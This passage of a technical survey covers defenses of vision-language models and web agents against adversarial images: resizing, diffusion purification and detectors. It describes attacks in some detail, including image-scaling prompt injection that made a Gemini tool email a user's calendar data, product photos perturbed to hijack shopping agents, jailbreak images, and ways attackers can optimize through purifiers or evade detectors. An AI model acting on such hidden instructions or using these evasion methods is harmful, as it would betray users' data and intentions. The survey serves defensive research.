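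On a benchmark of ordinary image questions, SmoothVLM noticeably reduced the quality of the answers, while DPS kept it close to that of the undefended model. Both take much more computation than a JPEG re-encode, since SmoothVLM needed ten answers per question in this test and DPS needs at least four. DPS also depends on the crops being free of the attack, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. M-Attack-V2 would be a natural test of DPS because it uses random crops.

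### When resizing creates the attack

Resizing can also enable an attack. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated large images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once a system shrinks them for its model. Because the model reads the text, the attacker needs to know how the system resizes images but doesn't need gradients or a surrogate model.

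The trick works because some resizing methods sample the original sparsely. Shrinking an image to an eighth of its width and height leaves one pixel for every 64. Nearest-neighbor resizing copies just one of those 64. In their basic forms, bilinear resizing blends 4 source pixels and bicubic resizing blends 16, with unequal weights. An attacker who controls the pixels with the most weight can therefore control what the small image shows, while the large one still looks harmless. Engineers call this effect aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart can form a pattern that no one would see in the original. Xiao and colleagues (2019) had already used it to fool image classifiers, and Quiring and colleagues (2020) analyzed its causes and proposed a defense.

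Trail of Bits made the attack work on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product. In the most serious case, a user gave the command-line tool an ordinary-looking picture, and the hidden text made it email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool could do this because its connection to Zapier, a service that links apps, approved every action by default without asking the user. The user couldn't notice the text because the tool showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed the image at full size, not the reduced version the model received.

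An attacker may not need to work out the resizing method in advance. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted images by trial and error, using only the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report success in 87% of trials with one search method and 91% with another. The evidence is weak because they used only 20 images and one model, and their figures are inconsistent. Their abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, and they report fewer queries per trial (12 to 16) than rounds of adjustment (23 to 32), although each round requires a query.

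A more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), uses a different mechanism. Its generated pictures show busy textures, such as woven fabric or dense foliage, whose broad light and dark areas form letters. At 512×512 pixels, the texture distracts from the letters. Shrinking the picture averages the texture away and leaves the letters, so a resizing method that uses every source pixel does not help. An attack counted as successful if a model missed the instruction at full size and reported it after shrinking.

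At 64×64 pixels, the attack succeeded in 58.75% of cases on average across four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.7% at 128×128 and 5.6% at 336×336, so the attack mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically. A model that reads an instruction also may not obey it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, two agents took an action that served the attacker in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for the baseline images.

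Simple transformations gave almost no protection against these pictures. In a separate test on an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defense and 67% to 69% of the time with careful resampling, a median filter, JPEG at quality 75 or blur. A majority vote over five randomly masked copies left the success rate at 68%. All of these operations are gentle enough to preserve large shapes such as the letters.

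Trail of Bits advises against looking for a safe resizing algorithm. It recommends that operators stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a system must resize, it should show the user exactly what the model will see. The firm considers the strongest measure to be requiring user confirmation before text inside an image can trigger a sensitive action. A preview does little when a web agent's user isn't watching, so confirmation matters more in that case. Any detector should also run on the resized version, because one that examines the full-size upload may approve an image that the model never sees.

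Zhao and colleagues propose ScaleGuard, which checks for the mismatch directly. A model reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the large version appears consistently in the small ones. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After one round of retraining the image generator on pictures that had slipped past ScaleGuard, the attack succeeded in 42.5% of cases without the check and 15.0% with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean images, though with a sample that small, the false positive rate could still be up to about 4%. It also has to read every image ten times, which would be a lot of extra computation for an operator whose system never shrinks images that far.

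## Cleaning images with diffusion models

Random noise strong enough to disrupt an attack also hides detail that the assistant needs. Diffusion purification adds even more noise, enough to mask the perturbation, and then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean image from what remains. The diffusion model can fill in plausible detail where the noise has destroyed the original.

### How DiffPure works

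Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the method under the name DiffPure. It works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level t between 0 (the image as it arrived) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Mix the image with random noise up to that level.
3. Run the diffusion model from t back to 0. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the picture, and the purifier subtracts a little of it and adds a little fresh noise.
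4. Pass the result to the model that needs the image.

In symbols, step 2 is

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1−ᾱ) · ε,

where x is the incoming image with its pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and ε is noise drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. As t rises, ᾱ falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades while the noise grows. One round of step 3 is

xₜ₋₁ = [ xₜ − βₜ/√(1−ᾱₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t) ] / √(1−βₜ) + √βₜ · z,

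where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise, βₜ sets how much noise belongs to that step, and z is the fresh noise. Here t counts steps, usually out of 1,000, so a noise level of 0.1 means starting at step 100.

Developers train the network on ordinary pictures by adding known noise and minimizing the squared difference between that noise and ε̂. Training uses no attacks and no knowledge of the model behind the purifier, so an operator can put the same purifier in front of any model. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, DiffPure gave a classifier 70.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 5 points more than the best adversarial training without extra data. Stronger attacks have since lowered such figures.

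### Comparing the perturbation with the noise

Whether the noise hides a perturbation depends on their relative sizes. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1 doubles every difference, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 0.063 and one of 64/255 becomes 0.502. With ᾱ = 0.9, mixing multiplies both by √0.9, which leaves 0.060 and 0.476. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316, which is more than five times the smaller perturbation but only about two-thirds of the larger one. At a single pixel, the noise would therefore hide whether the attacker had raised or lowered the value by 8 steps, but a change of 64 steps would often still show.

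Hiding a perturbation of 64/255 as well as ᾱ = 0.9 hides one of 8/255 requires noise eight times as strong relative to the picture. ᾱ must then fall to about 0.12, which leaves the picture with about a third of its contrast.

The table gives the same comparison for several noise levels, using a common schedule in which β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20, so ᾱ = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²) with t between 0 and 1. The third column gives the noise's standard deviation in 8-bit brightness steps, after correcting for the lost contrast. The last two columns divide the perturbation by that noise.

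| Noise level t | ᾱ | Noise in brightness steps | 8/255 relative to noise | 64/255 relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 18 | 0.44 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 43 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 92 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 157 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 259 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Comparing single pixels understates the attacker's chances, because a perturbation can shift many neighboring pixels in the same direction. Averaging over an 8×8 block preserves that shift but divides the noise by eight. At ᾱ = 0.9, the 8/255 perturbation is then 1.5 times the noise, and the 64/255 one is 12 times. A diffusion model must similarly combine information from neighboring pixels to recover the broad shapes in a noisy image, so it tends to recover smooth perturbations too. Like JPEG, diffusion purification therefore works best on fine-grained perturbations.

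### How much noise is enough

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily reduces the statistical difference between clean and attacked images. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ) + C₂ · ln(1/ᾱ),

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixels, and C₂ depends on the network. The last two terms grow with the noise, so too much of it can destroy the picture's content along with the perturbation.

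The limit is never smaller than the perturbation, so the proof doesn't guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the original. Purification may instead replace the attacker's change with a random one, which can be larger and still do less harm. The CIFAR-10 tests fit this explanation. When Nie and colleagues left out the fresh noise during denoising, clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. However, their attackers optimized images through the purifier, so randomness may have helped partly by making the attackers' calculations harder.

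In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested DiffPure at three noise levels on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. As the noise level rose from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4, clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.9% to 61.7%. Robust accuracy rose from 40.6% to 48.2%, then fell to 41.7% because the classifier could no longer recognize many of the pictures.

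The best noise level also depends on what the model has to find in the image. On portraits, Nie and colleagues used 0.5, and a classifier that only had to detect eyeglasses still classified 93.8% of clean images correctly. An assistant that has to read a price tag can tolerate far less noise.

### Choosing a noise level for each image

A single noise level is too high for some images and too low for others. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an image of a dog that a classifier labeled "frog" after purification at level 0.1 but labeled correctly at 0.06. Another image still carried its perturbation after purification at 0.1.

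Their method, SSNI, sets the level according to how unnatural an image looks to the diffusion model. It uses the score, ∇ log p(x), which is the direction in which changing the pixels would make the image more probable. The score tends to be long for improbable images and short for natural ones. SSNI computes

t(x) = f( ‖s(x)‖, t* ),

where s(x) is a network's estimate of the score, t* is the usual fixed level, and f raises the level as the score gets longer. To justify this, Sun and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that scores grew steadily with the budget. They report that adding SSNI to three existing purifiers improved both clean and robust accuracy. The evidence for the link between score and perturbation covers only small budgets, and only PGD attacks that were free to use fine-grained noise.

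Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed DiffCAP specifically for VLMs. It adds noise until the image's embedding, the vector by which a vision encoder summarizes the whole picture, stops changing much:

1. Compute the embedding with a public CLIP encoder.
2. Raise the noise level by 0.01 and compute the embedding again.
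3. If the cosine similarity between the last two embeddings is below 0.96, repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop and denoise the image with a diffusion model.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold of 0.96 using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. They added noise to both images in each pair until the two groups' similarity scores were statistically indistinguishable, then took the clean group's average score. DiffCAP typically needed about two-thirds fewer diffusion steps than DiffPure, so it preserved more of the image.

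The table shows CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5 on a set of everyday photographs, against gray-box attackers. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 100. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG compression with trainable settings.

| Defense | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
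| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 5.0 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 | not tested |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 |

JPEG-DL was competitive at 2/255 but useless at 16/255, while both diffusion purifiers kept most of the captions' quality. On clean images, DiffCAP scored higher than no defense, probably by chance, since the test used 500 images. For attacks above 4/255, Fu and colleagues required DiffCAP to use a noise level of at least 0.04 regardless of the embeddings, and this minimum matters at larger budgets.

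DiffCAP also worked against an image meant to make MiniGPT-4 answer harmful requests. Out of 40 requests, the model gave 24 harmful answers with the attacked image, 14 with the purified one and 16 with a clean one. Purification removed the attack's effect, but it didn't prevent the harmful answers that the model gives without an attack.

### More noise where the model looks

Pei and colleagues vary the noise within a single image. They argue that a perturbation does most of its damage in the regions that a classifier relies on, so those regions need the most noise, while lighter noise elsewhere preserves the rest of the content. Their purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, finds these regions from the strength of the classifier's internal activations and marks them with a mask M, which is 1 inside the regions and 0 outside. On ImageNet, the noisy image is

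x′ = M · x(0.4) + (1 − M) · x(0.2),

where x(0.4) and x(0.2) are the image at those two noise levels.

As the noise level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the diffusion model redraws only the masked regions. It takes the surroundings from the incoming image and adds fresh noise to them to match the current level. Below 0.2, it denoises the whole image together. At 0.4, the noise is so strong that the model has to invent much of the fine detail inside the mask, using the surroundings as a guide.

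On ImageNet, Divide-and-Conquer reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 60.1% robust accuracy, compared with 72.9% and 48.2% for DiffPure at its best level. Computing the mask requires access to the protected model's activations, so the operator of a closed model would have to compute it on a different model and hope that both attend to the same parts of the image.

### Cleaning the embedding instead of the pixels

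*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) corrects the image's CLIP embedding instead of its pixels. CLIP can classify an image by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is most similar to the image's. One version of CLIPure uses a diffusion model trained on embeddings to move an attacked embedding toward more probable values. Another, CLIPure-Cos, uses no generative model. It moves the image's embedding closer to that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a." and is hundreds of times faster than earlier purifiers. On ImageNet at 4/255, CLIPure raised the best robust accuracy from 59.6% to 72.6%.

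This success did not carry over to captions. In Fu and colleagues' test, LLaVA's captions of images attacked at 4/255 scored 3.4 with CLIPure and 3.1 with no defense. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because CLIPure cleans only the single vector that summarizes the image. A CLIP classifier uses only that vector, but LLaVA's language model reads the vectors for the individual patches. CLIPure also requires access to the inside of the vision encoder, so an operator can't use it with a rented model.

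### Adapting purifiers to assistants

Diffusion models usually work at a fixed image size, which is awkward for assistants that receive screenshots and documents. According to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), DiffPure-VLM resizes every input to 256×256 pixels, while F3 can handle any size because it purifies images with noise instead of a diffusion model.

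Other defenses train the purifier on attacks or also change the user's prompt. In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) started with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They fine-tuned it on pairs of attacked and clean images, with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. A second fine-tuned model then writes a protective prefix for the user's question.

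Both CoDefend and DiffPure lowered the success rate of targeted attacks to 0%, so answer accuracy compares them better. When Zhu and colleagues trained on a single attack and tested BLIP-2 against it, accuracy on questions about attacked images was 23.1% without a defense, 52.9% with DiffPure, 64.5% with CoDefend's purifier and 65.3% with the purifier and prefix together. Against an attack that was not in the training data, accuracy on another model, BLIP, was 74.8% with DiffPure and 89.0% with the purifier, but adding the prefix to the purifier lowered accuracy to 82.7%. On MiniGPT-4, DiffPure was slightly better than CoDefend against the same new attack.

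CoDefend also changed clean images less. LLaVA-1.5's captions scored 95.1 for similarity to the images without a defense, 91.0 with CoDefend's purifier and 79.5 with DiffPure. Training a purifier on attacks therefore seems worthwhile, though it makes the purifier more dependent on particular attacks than DiffPure is. None of the attacks in these tests took the purifier into account.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built *BlueSuffix* for the narrower purpose of stopping jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's refusals. It purifies the image in the same way as DiffPure, has GPT-4o rewrite the user's text without changing its meaning, and appends a short suffix written by a small language model. They trained the suffix writer by reinforcement learning, giving it a reward of 1 when a judge model rated the VLM's answer as harmless and 0 otherwise, and penalizing it for drifting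 too far from its original behavior.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues report that BlueSuffix cut the success of a leading jailbreak attack by about 70% on open models and about 50% on commercial ones. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the image purifier contributed. The text components would probably do little for a shopping agent, because a request to buy a backpack is harmless whichever backpack the agent chooses.

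### A test on shopping pages

Most of these tests used single photographs and perturbation budgets of 16/255 or less. Researchers who attacked web agents, including Han and colleagues, had not tried a diffusion purifier as a defense. Lin and colleagues did so in November 2026 with AgenticPure, a procedure for testing purifiers placed in front of an agent.

The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a 960×540-pixel page with a search request and five products, and must choose the requested product. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255 so that the agent picks it instead. The changes are visible, but two people identified the products in the altered photos at least as accurately as in clean ones, so each page still has a clear right answer. The main test assumes a gray-box attacker.

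For each page, Lin and colleagues prepared eight altered photos using the undefended model. Five contain only smooth, low-frequency changes. The other three are "web-hardened", meaning they were optimized to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. A defense's score on a page is its result against whichever photo harms it most. Without a defense, the web-hardened photos fooled the agent on 37 of 60 pages, and on 31 after typical web processing, which shrank each photo to half size, saved it as a JPEG at quality 75 and enlarged it again. The smooth photos fooled the agent on 41 pages before this processing and on 2 afterward.

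Lin and colleagues cut each page into overlapping tiles of 256×256 pixels to avoid shrinking it, then purified each tile and blended the results. Resizing the whole input to 256×256 reduced accuracy far more, especially on text. They ran Divide-and-Conquer with its original 200 denoising steps and with four, which was over 40 times faster. Because every run uses different noise, they averaged the agent's scores over four purified copies of each page.

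A purifier can look better than JPEG just because it alters the image more. Lin and colleagues therefore ran each simple transformation at the setting with the largest clean accuracy loss that did not exceed the four-step purifier's 3.0 points. The first three rows of the table show these matched transformations, and the three columns on the right give robust accuracy.

| Defense | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Web-hardened photos | Same, after web processing | All eight photos, new pages |
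|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 68.3% | 44.0% |
| 3 bits per color | 3.0 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 2.5 | 33.8% | 65.8% | 42.7% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 3.0 | 85.0% | 90.8% | 83.2% |
| Divide-and-Conquer, 200 steps | 3.0 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 88.3% | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 31.7% | 60.0% | 39.2% |

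The four-step purifier kept 85.0% robust accuracy against web-hardened photos, while no matched transformation kept more than 40.0%. The 45-point gap is uncertain because the test used only 60 pages (95% interval: 31 to 56 points), but it was almost as large on 273 new pages. Stronger compression doesn't close the gap. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% robust accuracy but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy, so it was worse than the purifier on both measures, although it needs far less computation. The purifier's advantage also depends on attackers not knowing about it, because its robust accuracy fell to 57.5% when they optimized photos through it.

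The product photos may have favored the purifiers because both the photos and the diffusion model's training data came from ImageNet. A real shop's images also include drawings, packaging with small print and photos with text on them, which a model trained on ImageNet may reconstruct less faithfully.

### Why masks and estimated noise levels added nothing

Divide-and-Conquer did well on these pages, but not because of its mask. Without the mask, robust accuracy against all eight photos fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference small enough to be chance, and clean accuracy barely changed. On the new pages, the difference was 1.6 points. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

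The page layout may explain this. The mask is supposed to spare the less important parts of an image, but on a shopping page, sparing them doesn't preserve clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photos, the agent lost about as much clean accuracy as when they purified the whole page. The mask also covered 15% of the page, while the five photos take up about 30%, so at least half of the photo area received only the lower noise level of 0.2.

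That lower level is nearly sufficient by itself. Lin and colleagues also tested plain purification at fixed levels, with two denoising steps and no mask:

| Fixed noise level | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Robust accuracy, all eight photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 1.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.175 | 2.5 | 75.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

The large rise between 0.1 and 0.2 fits the earlier calculation. A perturbation of 64/255 is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1 and 0.7 times at 0.2. Above 0.3, lost detail outweighs any further gain.

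SSNI set the noise level too low. The level averaged 0.048 on the attacked pages and was about 0.078 on the tiles that covered the altered photo. At 0.078, the noise has a standard deviation of about 34 brightness steps, while the perturbation can be as large as 64. A fixed level of 0.175 matched SSNI's clean accuracy and had robust accuracy 18.3 points higher. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to SSNI's estimate of how unnatural an image looks. When they added smooth perturbations to a photo, the estimated level rose by only 0.0008. The diffusion model treats smooth changes in brightness or color like ordinary image content, unlike the fine noise on which Sun and colleagues had tested the method.

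They do not explain DiffCAP's result, but its low noise level is a likely cause. DiffCAP's robust accuracy against all eight photos was 30.0%, close to the 33.3% for a fixed level of 0.048, so it probably stopped near its minimum of 0.04 on most pages. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of only 18 brightness steps. DiffCAP's stopping rule may also be unsuited to strong perturbations. It checks whether the embedding has stopped changing, but a strongly perturbed photo's embedding can be stable because the perturbation still dominates it. Changing the encoder or recalibrating the threshold helped little, with results between 28.3% and 35.0%.

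A faulty implementation is an unlikely cause. Lin and colleagues first ran the purifiers on the original papers' data and got similar results. Their implementation of DiffCAP scored 80.5% on attacked images for which Fu and colleagues had reported 80.9%. The methods also did better against smaller perturbations. On questions about text in photographs attacked at 8/255, accuracy was 22.8% with no defense, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with the four-step purifier. SSNI's estimate seems adequate for the perturbations it was designed for, but it fails when the attacker can make larger and smoother ones.

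Even the successful purifier left a median of 91% of smooth perturbations' energy (the sum of the squared pixel changes) in the photo after four-step purification. The agent still usually chose correctly, so purification must have broken up the part of the pattern that misled it. An attacker who knows the purifier can look for a pattern that still misleads the agent after purification.

### Replication on a second model

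Lin and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with new perturbations computed for that model. This model was easier to attack. Without a defense, the web-hardened photos fooled it on 54 of 60 pages. The four-step purifier achieved 78.3% robust accuracy, while simple transformations that lost no more clean accuracy than the purifier achieved at most 28.3%. SSNI achieved 30.0% and DiffCAP 18.3%.

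The mask again made no difference. Robust accuracy was 78.3% with it, without it, and with plain purification at a fixed level of 0.2. A fixed level is convenient for operators of closed models because it requires no access to the model's activations. But the two models belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for VLMs with a different vision encoder.

On this model, the purifier's advantage over random noise was much smaller for photos that had gone through web processing. It kept 90.0% robust accuracy on them, compared with 76.7% for random noise with a standard deviation of 16/255. An operator who receives only images that another site has already shrunk and recompressed would gain less from a diffusion model than the main comparison suggests.

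## Detecting perturbed images before the model answers

Diffusion purification alters every image, although almost all images are harmless. A detector can let most of them through unaltered. Researchers have built detectors for VLMs that examine the model's output after a transformation, the match between the image and some text, the pixels, or the model's internal activity. What a detector examines determines where an operator can install it and which attacks it can catch.

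Many published detectors recognize harmful requests rather than perturbations. In a typical jailbreak test, every attacked input pairs an altered image with a harmful request, such as how to break into a government database, so a detector can score well by reacting to the request alone. Such a detector would be useless to a shopping agent whose user asks for a backpack and whose only hostile input is a photo. Tests of hijacks, where the user's request is harmless, are therefore more informative for an assistant that reads strangers' images, but they are much rarer.

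### Comparing outputs before and after a transformation

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced feature squeezing for image classifiers in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the image as it arrived.
2. "Squeeze" the image with a simple transformation, such as bit-depth reduction or smoothing, and run the classifier again.
3. Add up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities.
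4. Flag the image if the total exceeds a threshold.

It flags an image x when ‖f(x) − f(g(x))‖₁ > τ, where f gives the class probabilities, g is the transformation and τ is the threshold. The transformation should disrupt a fragile perturbation without changing the classification of a clean image.

In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to VLMs by comparing captions instead of probabilities. The adapted version's accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Captions are probably part of the reason, because their wording can change even when the image is clean. The method also misses any attack that survives the transformation, since both outputs are then wrong in the same way. The agent still clicked on most WebMirage photos after JPEG compression, so comparing its clicks with and without compression would usually have missed the attack.

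JailGuard, a later method, has the VLM answer several altered copies of an input and flags the input if the answers diverge. It works best when the model refuses some copies and answers others, so it depends on the model's safety training. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that JailGuard detected 94% of jailbreaks with GPT-4V but only 32% with InstructBLIP. JailGuard also took eight to nine times as long as answering the question once.

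### Comparing the image with the user's question

Xu, Qi and colleagues proposed a cheaper detector, CIDER, for jailbreak images computed with gradients. They found that such an image lies closer to a harmful query, in the space of embeddings, than a clean image does. The similarity itself varies too much from query to query to be a useful signal, so CIDER measures how far it falls when a diffusion model denoises the image:

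1. Compute embeddings of the user's text and of the image with LLaVA's public encoders.
2. Denoise the image for 350 iterations, and compute a new image embedding every 50.
3. Subtract each denoised version's similarity to the text from the original's.
4. If any of these differences exceeds the threshold, refuse the request. Otherwise, give the original image to the main model.

CIDER runs before the main model and doesn't need its weights. Xu, Qi and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images would pass. At that threshold, CIDER detected 79.7% of 800 attacked inputs and 93.9% of inputs from a second attack. It added about one second per input.

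Those figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The 800 inputs combined 160 harmful queries with what appear to be only five perturbed images. The clean images used to set the threshold were also paired with harmful queries unrelated to the pictures. An ordinary question usually matches its picture, and denoising can weaken that match even when the image is clean. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary questions about images, CIDER lowered the models' scores by about 30%. Since accepted images reach the model unchanged, the loss must come mainly from refusing harmless questions, so the false positive rate there was probably far above 5%.

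Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) retested CIDER with ordinary questions as the clean inputs in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, and their results support this suspicion. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked input a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. On LLaVA-1.6, CIDER's AUROC was 0.35 against an attack by Qi and colleagues, even though images from that attack were used to develop CIDER. It usually rated the ordinary inputs as more suspicious than the attacked ones. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught none of the attacks. Liang and colleagues were promoting their own detector, but their result fits the large loss on MM-Vet.

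CIDER also has no obvious way to detect hijacks. It relies on the perturbation moving the image toward a harmful query, but a photo optimized to get clicked need not resemble the user's question.

### Redrawing the image from its caption

MirrorCheck, the detector by Fares and colleagues, looks for a mismatch between a picture and what the model says about it:

1. Have the VLM describe the image.
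2. Give the description to an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, which draws a new picture.
3. Compute embeddings of both pictures with one or more image encoders.
4. Flag the original if the average cosine similarity is below a threshold.

If an attack makes the model describe a dog as a cat, the generator draws a cat, and comparing it with the input image using the encoders should reveal the difference. MirrorCheck needs the main model's output but not its weights, so an operator can use it with a rented model, as long as the assistant waits for the check before showing or acting on the answer.

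Fares and colleagues tested their detector mainly on attacks that change captions and answers, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images in each test. With five encoders, it caught 89.1% of the images altered by one attack on BLIP-2 and wrongly flagged 11.1% of clean ones. For the same attack on Img2Prompt, the rates were 83.4% and 16.7%. On MiniGPT-4, its accuracy was only 66%. They chose the threshold that maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives equal weight to missed attacks and false alarms. An operator who receives few attacks would need a threshold that flags far fewer clean images.

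MirrorCheck can fail if its encoder is poorly chosen. With CLIP ViT-B/32 as the only encoder, it caught just 36.8% of the images from one attack on UniDiffuser and flagged 63.6% of clean images. This is probably because the attackers had used the same encoder to compute their images, so its embeddings reflected the picture they wanted the model to see. Averaging over several encoders reduces this problem. The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with fewer generation steps and slightly worse detection.

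MirrorCheck can only catch attacks that make the model describe the image incorrectly. If a perturbation makes an agent click on a backpack, the model may still describe the backpack correctly. This limit may explain why MirrorCheck caught fewer than 2% of jailbreaks on average, at a 1% false positive rate, when Liang and colleagues retested it.

### Frequency patterns and masked copies

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, ran one of the few tests that include hijacks. Their detector combines two scores. The frequency score uses only the pixels:

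1. Apply a Fourier transform, which breaks the whole image down into wave patterns and gives the strength M(u,v) of each.
2. Divide the energy of the fine patterns by that of the coarse ones.
3. Compute Σ q log q, where q is each pattern's share of the total strength. This number is zero when a single pattern has all the strength, and it becomes more negative as the strength spreads more evenly over many patterns.
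4. Average the two numbers.

The embedding score measures how the vision encoder reacts when most of the picture disappears:

1. Make 50 copies of the image, each with 99% of it masked at random.
2. Add up the copies' embeddings and subtract the embedding of the full image.
3. Do the same for 32 images known to be malicious, and average the results into a reference vector.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the new image's vector and the reference.

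DE-FIVE's final score is α times the frequency score plus (1 − α) times the embedding score, with α set to 0.2 for hijacks and 0.1 for jailbreaks. An operator can compute the frequency score before the image reaches any model. The embedding score requires the vision encoder's internal activations and about 50 extra passes through it.

For the hijacks, Zhong and colleagues used 300 perturbed images. These images make a model answer the user's question, but in a different language, in another tone, with a political slant or with added spam. The table shows AUROC on LLaVA-1.6.

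| Detector | Hijacks | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| JailGuard | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| MirrorCheck | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DE-FIVE, frequency score only | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DE-FIVE, embedding score only | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| DE-FIVE, both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GradSafe, which compares an input's gradients with those of unsafe prompts, did well on jailbreaks but only slightly better than guessing on hijacks, as expected of a detector of harmful requests. DE-FIVE computes both of its scores from the image alone, so a harmless request doesn't hide the attack.

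The hijack test had only 25 clean images. A single false alarm would mean a false positive rate of 4%, and even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 11%. Zhong and colleagues report neither false positive rates nor running times, and they chose α based on its results on the test itself. They also did not check whether reference images from one attack help detect another. The clean images all came from ImageNet, so screenshots and scanned documents, which have many sharp edges, would need a separate threshold for the frequency score.

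### Detectors of harmful requests

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, built a detector that runs before the main model and compares each input with a list of forbidden subjects:

1. Have GPT-4o turn a content policy into about 40 concepts for each category of harm, such as "data breaches" under privacy, and store their CLIP embeddings in a memory.
2. Compute how strongly the user's text and image each match every concept.
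3. Pass these matches through an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, trained only on safe inputs.
4. Flag the input if the reconstruction is poor, since the pattern of matches is then unlike those of safe inputs.

When an input strongly matches a concept, JailDAM also replaces its least-used concept with the part of the input that its existing concepts do not explain. This lets it adapt to new kinds of harmful content while in use.

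JailDAM had an overall AUROC of 0.955 on three collections of jailbreaks and was about 60 times faster than the next-fastest detector in the comparison. Nian and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. They designed JailDAM to detect jailbreaks that put harmful content into the image as readable text or a recognizable scene, not perturbations. A slightly altered photo of a backpack would match the same concepts as the original.

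Hidden-state detectors read the activations inside the VLM while it processes the input. They can raise an alarm before the model writes an answer, but only an operator with the weights can use them. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those that precede a refusal. NEARSIDE uses a single direction that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Liang and colleagues built a more elaborate version, Learning to Detect (LoD):

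1. At each layer, train a linear classifier to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe, using 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs without any attacks.
2. Keep the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate, and list their probabilities in a vector S.
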